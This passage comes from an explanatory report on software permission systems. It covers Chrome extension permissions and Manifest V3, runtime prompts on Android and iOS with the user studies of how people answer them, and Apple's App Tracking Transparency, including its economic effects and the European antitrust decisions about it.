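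A broad first request also makes later ones easier. When an extension requests a new permission, Chrome compares the old and new warnings to decide whether to disable it, according to the documentation of Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome. If a warning the user has already accepted covers the new permission, the extension keeps running. Oliver Dunk confirmed this to a developer in the forum thread *Extension new permissions* (Lobanov, 2025).

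Google's *Protect user privacy* tells developers not to "future proof" their extensions by requesting permissions they don't yet need. It recommends optional permissions, which an extension requests when the user turns to the feature that needs them. With optional permissions, the grammar checker in the example would keep all 98,000 users and ask for access to another site only when someone wanted to use it there. Maddock eventually made his new permission optional too, though he said this added a bit more friction.

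### When an extension changes hands

Chrome asks users for approval again when an extension's access grows, but someone else can take control of an extension without changing its access. Seetharam and colleagues recount how the owner of The Great Suspender, a popular extension, sold it to a developer who then added malicious code. In December 2024, attackers compromised Cyberhaven's business extension. Users had accepted its permissions because they trusted Cyberhaven, and those permissions still applied after the attackers gained control of the code.

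*Passwords and FIDO2 Are Meant To Be Secret* (2025) points out that a compromised extension is still confined to the permissions it already has. An attacker who can publish updates might try to add more, but Chrome would then disable the extension and ask its users to approve the new permissions, which could expose the attack. This protection is valuable if the extension works on a single site, but much less so if it already has access to every site, because the attacker then has little reason to request more.

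The same reasoning applies to the developer in the worked example, who avoids losing users by requesting access to every site a year early. During that year, 95,000 people are exposed on every site, although the extension needs access to only one.

### Manifest V3 and ad blockers

In 2019 Google announced Manifest V3, a new version of its rules for Chrome extensions. It requires all of an extension's code to be in the package that Google reviews, so extensions can no longer download and run new code after installation. In June 2024 Google began warning users of test versions of Chrome that older extensions would stop working. Most extensions could adapt to the rule about downloaded code, but another change affected how ad blockers work.

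Loading a web page involves many separate requests for text, images, scripts and advertisements. Before Manifest V3, an ad blocker could have Chrome hold each request until the blocker's own code allowed or blocked it. Seetharam and colleagues describe this as powerful but risky, since an extension could intercept and alter all of the user's web traffic. Under Manifest V3, the extension gives Chrome a list of rules in advance, and Chrome applies them.

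If a news page makes 40 requests, one of them to an advertising company, the old kind of blocker examines all 40 and stops that one. The new kind gives Chrome a rule against the company's address in advance, and Chrome stops the request without showing the blocker the other 39. Like a picker on a phone, this fits least privilege well, provided that a rule can express what the blocker is designed to block.

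A rule can use only the conditions that Google has provided, while the old blocker's code could take into account anything it knew about the page or earlier requests. Chrome also limits how many sets of rules an extension can have. Because an extension can no longer download new code, a blocker has less freedom to respond quickly when advertisers change their methods.

Google relaxed some of these limits when developers objected. After feedback in a group where browser makers and extension developers discuss common standards, it let each extension include up to 100 built-in rule sets instead of 50, and have up to 50 switched on at once instead of 10, according to Google's change log. It later let developers skip the store's review for some changes to their rules. In 2024 it added rules that depend on a server's reply, which many developers had requested. These are weaker than rules that block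 a request before it is sent, because they apply only after the request has reached the server.

The limits constrain what a blocker can do, but they don't show how many ads get through. Measuring that requires loading the same pages with the old and new versions of the same blocker, then counting the ads and trackers that appear and the pages that break. The test should include sites with the strongest defenses against ad blockers, where a fixed set of rules is most likely to fail. An average over popular sites could barely change even if blocking became noticeably worse for people who use the heavily defended ones.

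Google also had a conflict of interest, because it sells advertising and was deciding what ad blockers could do. Manifest V3 made ad blockers give up a method they relied on. Google's security argument was sound but limited, because extensions could still get access to every website at installation. That access lets an extension read the pages its user opens, which makes a malicious extension so dangerous. Seetharam and colleagues found that malicious developers had adapted to the new rules.

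## Runtime prompts on phones and in browsers

Chrome extensions still ask for most of their access at installation, but phone makers have largely abandoned that approach. In 2012 Apple extended its runtime prompts from location to contacts, calendars and photos, and in 2015 Google adopted them for the more sensitive permissions in Android 6.0. A user who refuses a request can keep the app.

Users could now allow or deny each kind of access separately, often when the reason for the request was clear. Someone who has just tapped "record" knows why the app needs the microphone. But developers choose when to ask, and an app can still request every permission when it first opens.

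Both companies' phones prompt the user the first time an app tries to use a permission. The answer applies to the app's later uses of that permission unless the user changes it in the settings. This rule is called ask on first use.

The new system reached Android users slowly. In November 2016, more than a year after Android 6.0 came out, only 24.3% of Android users had that version or a later one (Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues, *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions*, 2017). People who upgraded an older phone saw prompts only for apps they installed afterwards.

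### What the prompt offers

At first, users could only allow or refuse an app's request. Apple later let them limit an app's location access to when they are using it, and Google added the same option with Android 10 in 2019. A year later, Android 11 let users allow access to location, the microphone or the camera just once, after which the app has to ask again.

Radway and colleagues describe the rules in force in 2026. Android's prompt can let users refuse access, allow it once, or grant it lastingly. Most iOS prompts offer only two answers, but location prompts also let users allow access once.

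The two systems also differ in whether their prompts include a reason for the request. Apple requires developers to write a reason for each kind of sensitive access, shows it in the prompt, and rejects apps that omit it. Android's prompt names only the resource. Google does not require developers to explain the request elsewhere in the app, but it recommends that they do so on a separate screen before repeating a request the user has refused.

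### What apps did out of sight

Before Android had runtime prompts, *Android Permissions Remystified* (Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues, 2015) measured how often apps used the permissions they held. The researchers lent 36 people phones with a modified version of Android that logged every permission check. Participants used these phones in place of their own for a week and did not know the study was about privacy.

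The phones logged 27 million checks, or more than 100,000 per person per day. In 75% of cases, the user had no sign that the app was running, and in 60% the screen was off. Most of this activity was routine. The most frequent unseen check was for a network connection, which apps made about once every three seconds.

Apps obtained sensitive data, nearly always the phone's location, about 5,100 times per person per day. That is once every 17 seconds, so asking the user each time would make the phone unusable. Android displayed an icon when an app used the GPS sensor, but the icon appeared for only 0.04% of location requests. Apps usually worked out the location from mobile phone masts or nearby Wi-Fi networks, or reused a position that another app had already obtained.

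The phones also took occasional screenshots when an app used a more sensitive permission. At the end of the week, the researchers showed participants these screenshots, told them what the app had accessed, and asked whether they would have blocked it. Participants would have blocked 35% of the 423 requests, and 30 of the 36 people would have blocked at least one. They objected to 43% of the requests from apps they could not see and 29% of those from apps they could. The most common objection was that the app did not need the data; one participant, for example, could not see why an alarm clock needed their location.

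### Do people grant whatever an app asks for?

A common criticism of runtime prompts is that people tap "allow" without thinking. In each of two field studies that recorded people's answers on their own phones, participants granted about five out of six requests.

*Exploring decision making with Android’s runtime permission dialogs using in-context surveys* (Bonné, Peddinti and colleagues, 2017) followed 157 Android users in the United States for six weeks. A survey app on their phones detected when they answered a permission prompt and often asked why they made that choice. *A Large Scale Study of User Behavior, Expectations and Engagement* (Cao, Xia and colleagues, 2021) used a similar app to follow 1,719 people in ten countries and regions for 30 days. Several researchers on both studies worked at Google.

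The table compares these results with two studies in which people said what they would have refused. In the second, Wijesekera and colleagues (2017) questioned 131 members of a university research panel about once a day for an average of 32 days.

| Study | People | Duration | Requests refused | Effect of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonné and colleagues (2017) | 157 | 6 weeks | 16% | The app got no access |
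| Cao and colleagues (2021) | 1,719 | 30 days | 16.7% | The app got no access |
| Wijesekera and colleagues (2015) | 36 | 1 week | 35% | None |
| Wijesekera and colleagues (2017) | 131 | 32 days on average | 60% | None |

People refused far more in the two studies by Wijesekera and colleagues, where they could refuse without losing any features. The questions also covered repeated uses of a permission, many of them in the background, whereas a real prompt usually concerns the first use. The 16% figure is therefore the better guide to how people answer prompts, while the higher figures suggest how much access they would rather not give if they lost nothing by refusing.

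People may grant a permission because they want the feature that needs it, so a high grant rate does not show that they answer carelessly. In 68% of the grants that Bonné and colleagues asked about, people gave this as one of their reasons. People wanted the prompt to go away in 10% of grants and 13% of refusals, so impatience can lead to either answer.

If people were answering automatically, their answers should also vary little with the request. They varied a good deal:

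- Nearly half of Bonné and colleagues' participants refused at least one request during the six weeks.
- In the larger study, people refused 30% of requests for the microphone but only 12% of requests for storage.
- They refused 26.9% of requests they had not expected, compared with 12.2% of those they had.
- Refusals ranged from 12% in the United States to 25% in Argentina, and reached 33% in a small sample from Hong Kong.

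Bonné and colleagues found that women refused almost twice as often as men, 20% against 11%. Cao and colleagues found a smaller gap in their larger study, with women refusing 18% of the time and men 16%.

The criticism is still partly valid. People granted nearly three-quarters of the requests they had not expected. Since 28% of the requests in the surveys were unexpected, these grants made up about a fifth of all requests. Cao and colleagues asked about expectations just after each decision, so some people may have adjusted their answers to fit what they had done. Bonné and colleagues found that people said they minded giving access in 10% of the cases where they granted it.

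Habituation may explain some of these grants. Bonné and colleagues suggest that people have become less wary of location requests because they have seen so many, but did not test this. Ask-on-first-use does limit the number of prompts. Participants in the larger study made an average of 21 permission decisions in 30 days.

Both field studies probably attracted people who worry less than average about privacy, because participants had to let the survey app observe what was on their screens. In the larger study, another 2,207 people joined but left before the 30 days were up. But repeatedly asking participants to explain their decisions may have made them decide more carefully. These biases work in opposite directions, and neither study shows which was larger.

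### Stated reasons

Apple's requirement that developers give a reason seems likely to help users decide, and there is evidence that reasons change their answers. *The effect of developer-specified explanations for permission requests on smartphone user behavior* (Tan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2014) surveyed smartphone users online. According to Cao and colleagues' summary, people were significantly more likely to grant a request that came with an explanation. Reasons were optional on iOS at the time, and only 19% of the requests in about 4,000 iOS apps included one.

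Cao and colleagues looked for the same effect in real use on Android, where some apps show their own explanation before the system's prompt. People refused 7.1% of requests that followed an explanation and 15.4% of those that did not. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for permission type, app and person.

This comparison leaves out many of the people who said no, because the study counted only answers to the system's prompt. An app's explanation often comes with a "Not now" button, and if the user taps it, the app may never trigger that prompt. The researchers recognized the problem and identified 540 such cases among the explanations in English, compared with 1,804 explanations that led to a counted answer. If all 540 counted as refusals, the refusal rate after an explanation would be over a quarter, higher than the rate without one. That figure is too crude to replace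 the published one, partly because one person may have tapped "Not now" several times. But it leaves little support for the conclusion that explanations halve refusals in practice.

Explanations might still be worthwhile if they reduce the number of pointless system prompts. But an inaccurate explanation may persuade people as well as an accurate one, so whether explanations lead to better decisions depends on whether they are true. Cao and colleagues cite an analysis of about 83,000 Android apps by Liu and others, which found that fewer than a quarter of the apps explained their requests and that a significant proportion of the explanations gave the wrong purpose.

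### What people think they have allowed

A user can read a prompt carefully and still misunderstand it. At the end of their study, Bonné and colleagues asked participants how comfortable they would be if a particular app on their phone had certain information, without telling them that the app already had permission to obtain it. In 29% of cases, participants were not at all comfortable.

Storage caused the most discomfort. The researchers suggest that people may think an app requests storage access just to save files, when the permission also lets it see their photos. The 29% can't be compared directly with the 10% of grants that people minded at the time, because the later questions named the data more explicitly and also covered apps installed before the study. Some people may have objected only once they understood what the permission allowed.

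*Can Systems Explain Permissions Better?* (Shen, Wei and colleagues, 2021) also investigated misunderstandings of runtime permissions and recommended that phone systems give users more information about each permission. Apple partly does this by requiring developers to say why they want the data, but that reason doesn't necessarily explain everything the permission makes available.

The consequences of granting a permission have also become harder to foresee. In the 2026 experiment by Radway and colleagues, language models inferred details such as medical conditions, religion and finances from the phone data participants shared. Participants rated 48.8% of the inferences accurate and another 16.7% somewhat accurate.

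### One answer for many uses

Even a well-informed answer to a permission prompt covers only the situation in which the prompt appears. Suppose a person installs a bus app, taps "Find the nearest stop", and allows the app to use their location when prompted. The table shows five later uses.

| Later use of location | What the user would want | What the phone does |
|---|---|---|
| The user looks for a stop near work | Allow | Allows it |
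| The user looks for a stop near a hotel | Allow | Allows it |
| The user asks for directions home | Allow | Allows it |
| The app checks the location overnight | Refuse | Allows it |
| The app sends the location to an advertising company while the user reads a timetable | Refuse | Allows it |

No single answer is right for all five uses. The user's first answer, to allow access, is wrong for two of them. Refusing at the start would have been wrong for the other three and would have made the app much less useful.

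To estimate the error rate of ask on first use, Wijesekera and colleagues compared what their 131 participants said about an app's use of a permission on different occasions. They treated each person's first answer as a reply to a prompt, then checked whether later answers matched it. For the median participant, ask on first use was wrong about 15% of the time. The errors were split fairly evenly between allowing access that people wanted to refuse and refusing access they wanted to allow. Install-time permissions, which allow everything, were wrong 75% of the time by the same measure.

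The average combines two different groups. About 53% of participants gave nearly the same answer to every request, whether yes or no, so asking them once worked well. The other 47% varied their answers, depending partly on whether they could see the app. Ask on first use worked worse for this second group, and was wrong about 35% of the time for the median person in it.

The researchers simulated a rule that would ask users separately about an app when it was visible and when it was not. This raised the number of prompts over the study from about 12 to 16 per person without improving accuracy.

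The 15% estimate may also be too low because the simulation counted only requests that exposed data. Android 6.0 could prompt when an app made a harmless request, such as asking which location services the phone had, and then apply the answer when the app asked for the location itself.

The newer options on the prompt correct some of these errors. If the user of the bus app chooses "only while using the app", the phone blocks the overnight check, but the app can still send the location to the advertising company while the user is reading a timetable. Google Play's limits on background location, announced in 2020, also mainly restrict when an app can get the location.

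About 11% of the participants in the study by Cao and colleagues had Android 10, and they used the new option to limit two-thirds of their location grants to the time when they were using the app. They refused location requests about as often as people with older versions, 17% against 15%, so the option seems to have replaced many full grants without reducing refusals. When a system offers only yes and no, its grant rate will include many people who gave full access but would have preferred something narrower.

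After 24% of grants, people said they would rather have allowed access temporarily, and this preference was stronger when they felt less comfortable. Android 11 added single-use grants soon afterwards for three kinds of access. These bring back some of the prompts that ask-on-first-use was meant to avoid, but only for people who choose them.

Another option is to give the app less precise or less complete data. *SmarPer* (2017) describes an experimental permission system that let people allow a request, deny it, or give the app only partial information. As with "only while using the app", many people chose this middle option. It made up almost a third of all decisions, and 73% of participants found it useful.

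### Predicting the user's answer

If people's answers depend on circumstances but a phone can't ask every time, it could try to predict the answers. Wijesekera and colleagues trained a statistical model to do this from the type of permission, the time of day, whether the requesting app was visible, which app was on the screen, and the person's earlier answers in similar situations.

The researchers first tried to avoid prompts altogether. They trained a version on other people's answers and gave it information about each new user's habits, such as how they locked the phone and which kinds of websites they visited. This version was right 75% of the time for the median person, but only 56% of the time, little better than chance, for people whose answers depended on circumstances. It also reduced privacy, because the phone had to record people's browsing and calls to predict their preferences.

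A few prompts made the model much more accurate. It began with what it had learned from other people, then updated its predictions as the new user answered prompts that an ask-on-first-use system would have shown anyway. After 12 prompts, its median error was 3.2%, compared with about 15% for ask-on-first-use.

Most of the remaining errors affected the people who most needed the help, those whose answers varied. The model reduced the error for this group by 43%, to about 20%. For ten of the 131 participants, who were particularly hard to predict, the model was right only 60% of the time. The researchers suggested that the phone could identify such people from the model's low confidence and keep using ask on first use for them.

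The researchers tested the model's predictions against answers to hypothetical questions, so the 3.2% figure measures how well it predicted what people said they wanted. They also assumed that no developer would try to fool it. A developer who knew that phones allowed more access to visible apps would have a reason to keep an app visible for longer. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) later applied the same approach to AI agents in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, predicting people's decisions with 85.1% accuracy.

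### Prompts from websites

Web browsers also prompt users at runtime before a website can read their location, turn on the camera or microphone, or send notifications, and can remember the answer for that site. People visit many more websites than they install apps, often for less than a minute, so browsers have many more opportunities to interrupt them.

Notification requests are the clearest example of a badly timed prompt. A news site may ask to send notifications as soon as someone opens an article, before they know whether they want to come back. Refusing is easy, but such requests add to the number of prompts people see and make them more likely to dismiss later ones without reading them.

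In 2020, Google introduced a quieter form of this prompt in Chrome. For people who usually refuse notifications, and on sites where few visitors accept them, Chrome can replace the full prompt with a small sign that notifications are blocked. Anyone who wants them can click on it. This works well because most people's answer is predictable, and a wrong guess does little harm because it only stops the site from sending notifications. The change disadvantages visitors who would have accepted but miss the sign, and sites that want to bring readers back.

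Google has also developed a button that websites can place on their pages to request permissions such as location access. The browser controls the button and asks for permission only after the user clicks it, which shows some interest in the feature. Extensions that rely on activeTab similarly wait for a click. The button also helps people who refused a request but have since changed their minds. Without it, they may click on a map and find that it cannot locate them, with no obvious way to reverse a decision they may not remember making.

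### Did apps become less useful?

Runtime prompts created more work for developers. Users can now refuse a request, or revoke a permission in the settings months later, so an app has to check that it still has access and respond sensibly if it doesn't. An app that skips the check may crash or stop in the middle of a task.

In an early test, AppFence, the modified Android that withheld or faked private data, broke features in a third of the apps, according to Wijesekera and colleagues. Developers had written those apps for a system in which users could not refuse individual permissions, so they had little reason to plan for refusals. The result shows what happens when a platform imposes refusal on existing apps, and probably overstates the problem for apps written since.

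People's behavior after runtime prompts arrived suggests that refusals were usually tolerable. In 40% of the refusals that Bonné and colleagues asked about, people expected the app to work without the permission. In 35%, they did not use the feature that needed it, and in 40%, they were thinking that they could grant the permission later. These shares overlap because people could choose more than one reason. The answers are consistent with people trying an app with less access to see whether it still works.

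If many of them had found that it didn't, they would probably have gone back and changed their answers. In Cao and colleagues' study, people made about 8% of their decisions in the phone's settings, and 60% of those were grants, or about 1,700. They had refused about 4,900 requests at prompts. Even if every grant in the settings had reversed one of these refusals, nearly two-thirds of the refusals would have remained. Some people may instead have given in when an app asked again, and others may have put up with a missing feature or stopped using the app.

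Few people removed apps because of permissions. Participants cited discomfort with the permissions an app required in 4% of the removals that Bonné and colleagues asked about, although 15% of participants cited it at least once. They cited crashes or slowness in 6% of removals, and said the app did not work as expected in 16%. The researchers did not ask whether a refused permission had caused these faults, so the new system may have caused some of them.

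When denying a permission request had a drawback, it was often inconvenience. Participants in the 2015 study by Wijesekera and colleagues wanted to allow some requests because they would otherwise have to scroll through a list of stops or type in a postcode. Nine out of ten of these requests were for location.

Some people also granted access because they thought they had no real choice. In 24% of the grants that Bonné and colleagues asked about, people thought the app would not work without it. They were sometimes wrong, but a developer can design an app to stop working if the user refuses.

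The effect on developers' income is harder to judge from these studies because they followed users. Many apps use the same data to provide a feature and to sell advertising, so a user who allows or refuses location access does so for both. In 2021, Apple added a separate prompt for part of the advertising use with App Tracking Transparency.

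## Apple's App Tracking Transparency

In April 2021, with iOS 14.5, Apple began requiring apps to ask users for separate permission to track them across other companies' apps and websites for advertising. Apple calls this system App Tracking Transparency (ATT).

Unlike ordinary permissions, ATT mostly concerns what companies do with data after collecting it. It threatened the income of some large businesses, so economists and competition authorities have examined it closely.

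### What counts as tracking

Every iPhone has an advertising identifier, a code that is the same in every app. If a shoe shop's app and a news app both send this code to the same advertising company, the company can tell that the person reading the news looked at running shoes yesterday. It can then show them an ad for the shoes and later check whether they bought a pair. Before App Tracking Transparency (ATT), apps could use the identifier unless the user had opted out. ATT requires them to get the user's permission first. *Did Apple's App Tracking Transparency Framework Harm the App Ecosystem?* (Cheyre, Leyden and colleagues, 2026) describes this change as a shift from opt-out to opt-in.

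Companies can also recognize people by an email address or phone number, so Apple's rules cover more than the identifier. Apple's *Explore App Tracking Transparency*, a talk for developers, defines tracking as linking data from an app with data from other companies, either to target ads or to measure how well they work. Giving data to a data broker, a company that sells information about people it has no direct dealings with, also counts. The talk illustrates the definition with an imaginary app for finding places to eat:

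| What the app's developer does | Permission needed? |
|---|---|
| Chooses a breakfast ad using the person's searches in the app | No |
| Adds data from another app that the same developer owns | No |
| Uses an email address to match the person with another company's food delivery records, then chooses an ad | Yes |
| Does the same after scrambling the email address into a code | Yes |
| Sends the person's interests to a data broker | Yes |

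A company can therefore combine data from its own apps without showing this prompt. This benefits companies with many popular apps. Apple relies on the same distinction for its own advertising.

The prompt shows the developer's reason for asking and, in its original form, offers two answers, "Allow" and "Ask App Not to Track". An app can show it only once unless the user deletes and reinstalls the app. Users can change their answer later, or use a setting that stops all apps from asking. Apple forbids developers from withholding features from people who refuse.

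### What the phone can enforce

When a user refuses, iOS gives the app a row of zeros in place of the identifier. Apple later added a second technical control. According to Art+Logic's *A Primer on Apple's App Tracking Transparency* (2025), developers list the internet addresses they use for tracking, and the phone blocks connections to them if the user has refused. This helps when a developer has included another company's code without knowing everything it does, but it does little against a developer who leaves an address off the list.

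The rest of ATT depends on Apple's contract with developers and its review of their apps. A phone cannot detect whether an app's server is matching email addresses with another company's records. It also cannot prevent every kind of fingerprinting, which identifies a phone by a combination of details such as its settings, location and network connection. Apple bans fingerprinting even when the user has agreed to tracking. Shortly before ATT took effect, Hunton, a law firm, noted news reports that Apple had begun rejecting apps for fingerprinting. But apps need many of the same details for ordinary purposes, so a reviewer may not be able to tell what a developer wants them for.

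The label "Ask App Not to Track" was accurate because the phone withholds only the advertising identifier, and the user is asking the app not to track them by other means.

Some developers did not honor App Tracking Transparency. In *Goodbye Tracking?*, Kollnig, Shuba and colleagues (2022) compared versions of iPhone apps from before and after it took effect. They confirmed that apps lost access to Apple's advertising identifier when users refused tracking, which made tracking harder. But the apps contained about as many tracking libraries as before, and many still collected details that would allow fingerprinting. The researchers also found some apps working with a company's server to create a shared identifier from such details, in breach of Apple's rules.

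A library's presence doesn't prove that it tracks people who refuse, so the study doesn't show how much tracking continued overall. There is little other evidence. Kesler, Skiera and colleagues (2025), in *Existence, Antecedents and Consequences of Non-Compliance in Mobile App Markets*, note that few researchers have checked whether platforms uphold their own rules.

### How many people agree

Published opt-in rates range from 11% to 38%, partly because they are based on different groups of people. eMarketer's *The Shakeout From Apple's Privacy Update* gives the opt-in rate among Americans who had seen the prompt, while *Explaining App Tracking Transparency* (Rijo, 2026) gives the share of American iPhone users who could still be tracked. PPC Land (2026), the advertising news site that Rijo founded, reports two other figures, one from Adjust, which measures mobile advertising.

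| Opt-in or trackable share | Whom it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 11–15% | Users in the period after launch | PPC Land |
| 17.9%, down from 72.6% before ATT | iPhone users in the United States | Rijo |
| 37% in December 2021 | US users who had seen the prompt | eMarketer |
| 38% in early 2026, up from 35% a year earlier | Industry average | Adjust, via PPC Land |

The two American figures could both be right. Suppose that of 100 iPhone users, 48 see the prompt and the other 52 either have turned off all such requests or use apps that never ask. If 37% of the 48 agree, companies can track about 18% of the whole group. The lower figure is the one a developer needs to estimate how many customers can be tracked, and the higher one is useful for studying how people answer the prompt.

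An average also depends on the mix of apps and countries it covers. People may be more willing to agree in a game they play every day than in a shop's app they have just installed. Cao and colleagues found that refusals of ordinary Android permissions differed widely between countries, and answers to Apple's prompt probably do too. The similar figures for 2021 and 2026 therefore do not show that people's attitudes have stayed the same.

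Even at the highest of these rates, most people refuse. People refused Android's runtime prompts far less often, but they often risked losing a feature if they did. Refusal rates for Apple's prompt are much closer to the 60% that Wijesekera and colleagues found when refusing had no consequences, as one would expect when users lose nothing in the app by refusing. The word "track" probably also discouraged some people, an issue that later became part of the competition dispute.

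### From an opt-in rate to a loss

How much money an app loses because of ATT depends on its opt-in rate, but also on how many users the developer could track before ATT and how much less it earns from a user it cannot track.

For example, an app with 100,000 users might earn $1.00 a month in advertising from each user it can track and $0.50 from each of the others. These amounts are invented, but the tracking shares come from the table above.

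| | Users it can track | Other users | Monthly revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before ATT (72.6%) | 72,600 | 27,400 | $86,300 |
| After ATT, if 17.9% are trackable | 17,900 | 82,100 | $58,950 |
| After ATT, if 38% are trackable | 38,000 | 62,000 | $69,000 |

The loss is the drop in trackable users multiplied by the difference in revenue per user. In the 17.9% case, the loss is 54,700 × $0.50 = $27,350 a month, or 32% of the original revenue. In the 38% case, it is $17,300 a month, or 20%. Wrongly assuming that the app could track everyone before ATT would put the loss in the 17.9% case at 41%.

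The calculation assumes that the two prices stay the same, but advertisers might pay more for the few people they can still track, or take their money elsewhere and lower both prices. The $0.50 gap is also hard to measure. People who agree to tracking may spend more time in the app or buy more than people who refuse, so tracking may not account for all of the difference in what they earn for the developer.

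### Sellers who relied on Meta

ATT also affected businesses other than app developers. A small online shop may find most of its customers through ads on Facebook or Instagram, both owned by Meta. If Meta can connect a purchase to the person who saw the shop's ad, it can use that purchase to find similar people, but ATT made that connection harder to make.

*Evaluating the Impact of Privacy Regulation on E-Commerce Firms* (Aridor, Che and colleagues, 2025) measured how App Tracking Transparency affected online sellers. It used data on Meta, Google and TikTok ads from more than 4,200 sellers around the world. The change most affected ads that Meta aims at likely buyers. The paper found that the share of people who clicked on these ads fell by 37%, and that sellers responded by moving some of their spending from Meta to Google.

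The researchers then compared sellers that had depended heavily on Meta with those that had depended on it less. Revenue at the heavily dependent firms fell 8% to 40% relative to the others, depending on the method. Smaller firms bore most of the loss. An earlier version of the paper gave a single estimate of 37%, which people still quote, but the wide range in the later version better reflects the uncertainty.

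One seller's loss relative to another can be much larger than the loss to sellers as a whole. Suppose two shoe shops each sell $100,000 of shoes a month. After ATT, the one that relied on Meta sells $80,000, while the other picks up some of its customers and sells $110,000. The first shop now sells 27% less than the second, but their combined sales have fallen by only 5%. This difference matters when estimating what ATT cost the economy.

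The losses are also evidence that tracking had been useful to small businesses, a point UCLA Anderson Review makes in its summary of the study. A new shop with an unusual product depends more on finding the few people who might want it than a large retailer does, because the retailer already has many customers and a well-known name.

Meta told investors in February 2022 that Apple's changes would reduce its revenue by about $10 billion that year. This was a forecast, and Meta opposed ATT and had slowing growth to explain. Kollnig and colleagues cite a Financial Times estimate of roughly $10 billion in losses, but that estimate covers several large technology companies, so it does not confirm Meta's figure.

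### Whether apps got worse

Advertising companies predicted that ATT would harm apps too. If free apps earned less from ads, developers might start charging for them, stop improving them or leave the App Store. Two research groups tested this by comparing Apple's store with Google's, where ATT did not apply. They subtracted the change in Google's store from the change in Apple's to remove trends common to both.

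Kesler's *The Impact of Apple's App Tracking Transparency on App Monetization* examined how more than 580,000 iPhone apps made money. An early version found small increases in paid apps and in-app payments, with larger effects among new apps and those that relied more on tracking. Kesler thought the long-run effects might be larger. His revised study, published in July 2026, followed the apps for four years and found no such shift, according to PPC Land. ATT raised the likelihood that an app charged an upfront price by 0.071 percentage points, or about one app in 1,400. The study also found that apps' data collection increased.

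Cheyre and colleagues examined whether developers left and their apps declined after ATT began. In an earlier version of the paper, *The Impact of Apple’s App Tracking Transparency Framework on the App Ecosystem*, they reported that the number of iPhone apps dipped but soon recovered. They also found that average ratings and the number of new ratings fell only minimally for existing apps, while new apps received slightly more ratings than before.

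Developers did make some changes. In a smaller set of apps, the researchers found fewer code packages for selling advertising and more for payments and for signing users in. Payments offer another source of income. Sign-ins may have become more attractive because they give a developer information about its own users, which it can use for its own advertising without showing Apple's prompt. This might also partly explain why data collection increased, though neither study tested this.

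The comparison with Google's store could be wrong in either direction. Many developers offer the same app on both systems, and one who lost money on iPhones might also spend less on the Android version, so the comparison would understate the harm. If advertisers instead moved money from iPhones to Android, apps in Google's store would improve and ATT would look more harmful than it was. Still, a large decline in iPhone apps should have been visible in prices, ratings or the number of apps, and none of these showed one.

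App users therefore lost little that they could have noticed. These measures could miss a modest rise in the number of ads or a drop in their relevance, and no one counted the useful products that people never came across. Meta and small sellers that depended on it bore most of the measured cost, while Google gained some of the advertising that left Meta.

### Whether Apple held rivals to stricter terms

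Apple also sells advertising. It can choose ads using a person's searches and browsing in the App Store, and it does not show the ATT prompt for this because the data stays within one company. In some cases it asks for consent with its own prompt. Centrum.cz's *Apple dostal podmínku* compares the wording of the two prompts. Other companies' apps had to ask to "track" the user, who could refuse by choosing "Ask App Not to Track". In its own prompt, Apple said that personalized ads could be more relevant and let people turn them on or off.

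Publishers and advertisers complained that Apple's rules made it harder for them to get consent than it was for Apple. They also objected to having to ask twice. European law already required apps to get users' consent to tracking, as the Bundeskartellamt, Germany's competition authority, pointed out when it opened its case in 2022. A reader of a German news app might agree to personalized ads on the publisher's consent form, then refuse at Apple's prompt, and the publisher would lose access to the device's advertising identifier.

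Apple also has a financial interest in how apps make money. It often takes a commission when users pay for an app or a subscription, but generally gets no share of advertising revenue. Kesler's results suggest that ATT did little to move developers from advertising to upfront prices, so if Apple wanted that shift, it gained little. The results don't show whether Apple treated its competitors fairly.

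Apple replied that ATT protects privacy beyond what the law requires and that its own advertising does not combine data from different companies. German data protection authorities also viewed ATT favorably, though they did not consider it legally necessary. Apple's distinction is real, since people who search the App Store have reason to expect Apple to know about it, but it does not explain why Apple's own prompt should make consent sound helpful while the ATT prompt makes it sound dangerous. The Bundeskartellamt accepted that Apple could set stricter privacy rules than the law does, but it preliminarily found that the prompts differed more than the different uses of data could justify.

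Four authorities had reached decisions by late October 2026:

| Country | Date | Main objection | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | March 2025 | Unnecessary complexity that hurt smaller publishers | Fine of €150 million |
| Italy | December 2025 | Developers had to ask for consent twice | Fine of €98.6 million |
| Germany | August 2026 | Prompts favored Apple, and some apps had to ask twice | Binding commitments for seven years, with no fine or finding of infringement |
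| Poland | October 2026 | Different wording for Apple and its rivals | Binding commitments, with no fine |

None of them ordered Apple to abolish ATT, although Apple had warned in October 2025 that lobbying might force it to withdraw the feature in Europe (MacRumors, *Apple Warns App Tracking Transparency Could Be Disabled in Europe*, 2025). MacRumors also reported that a Paris judge declined in January 2026 to suspend ATT in France.

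### The new European prompt

The German settlement requires Apple to remove the word "tracking" and a warning hand symbol from the App Tracking Transparency prompt, and to make its own prompt more similar to that one. Developers get up to 4,000 characters, instead of one or two sentences, to explain why they want consent. They can also combine the App Tracking Transparency prompt with the consent form that European law requires, so that one answer counts for both.

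In September 2026, Apple announced that iOS 27.2 would bring a new tracking prompt to the whole European Union. *5 EU countries lose Apple's standard tracking prompt for a redesigned one* (Rijo, 2026) describes a full-page prompt that asks for permission to "link" the user's activity with data from other companies, with buttons that read "Allow" and "Reject". Developers must use it in Germany, France, Italy, Poland and Romania, and may use it elsewhere in the EU. In October, Rzeczpospolita's *UOKiK nakazuje zmiany w iOS. Apple modyfikuje zasady prywatności i reklam* reported that the changes were still to come in the next iOS update.

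An app will also be able to ask again after a year, whatever the user answered before, though a developer has little reason to ask someone who has already agreed. Users can still turn off all such requests in the settings.

Neither side of the dispute was fully satisfied. ZAW (2026), an association of the German advertising industry, said the decision gave companies a substantial basis for seeking damages from Apple. Reuter (2026) argued in *Kartellamt verpflichtet Apple zu manipulativem Design*, published on the digital rights site netzpolitik.org, that the authority had weakened a good warning and that users would have to dig through manipulative text to avoid tracking. A developer can now use about 650 words to make its case when the user is deciding, and Apple can't check every claim about what happens to the data. "Reject" also sounds more final than "Ask App Not to Track", although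 the phone still can't enforce most of what the user is rejecting.

The Bundeskartellamt says its aim is a free and informed choice, not a higher consent rate. A change in the rate will not show whether the agency succeeded, since people might agree more often because they understand the request better or because the warning is gone. The Polish decision requires Apple to report monthly consent and refusal figures for both prompts, from before and after the change. But the wording, layout, buttons and explanations will all change together, so the figures will not show which of them caused any change in the rate.

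## Google Play's limits on text messages, call logs and background location

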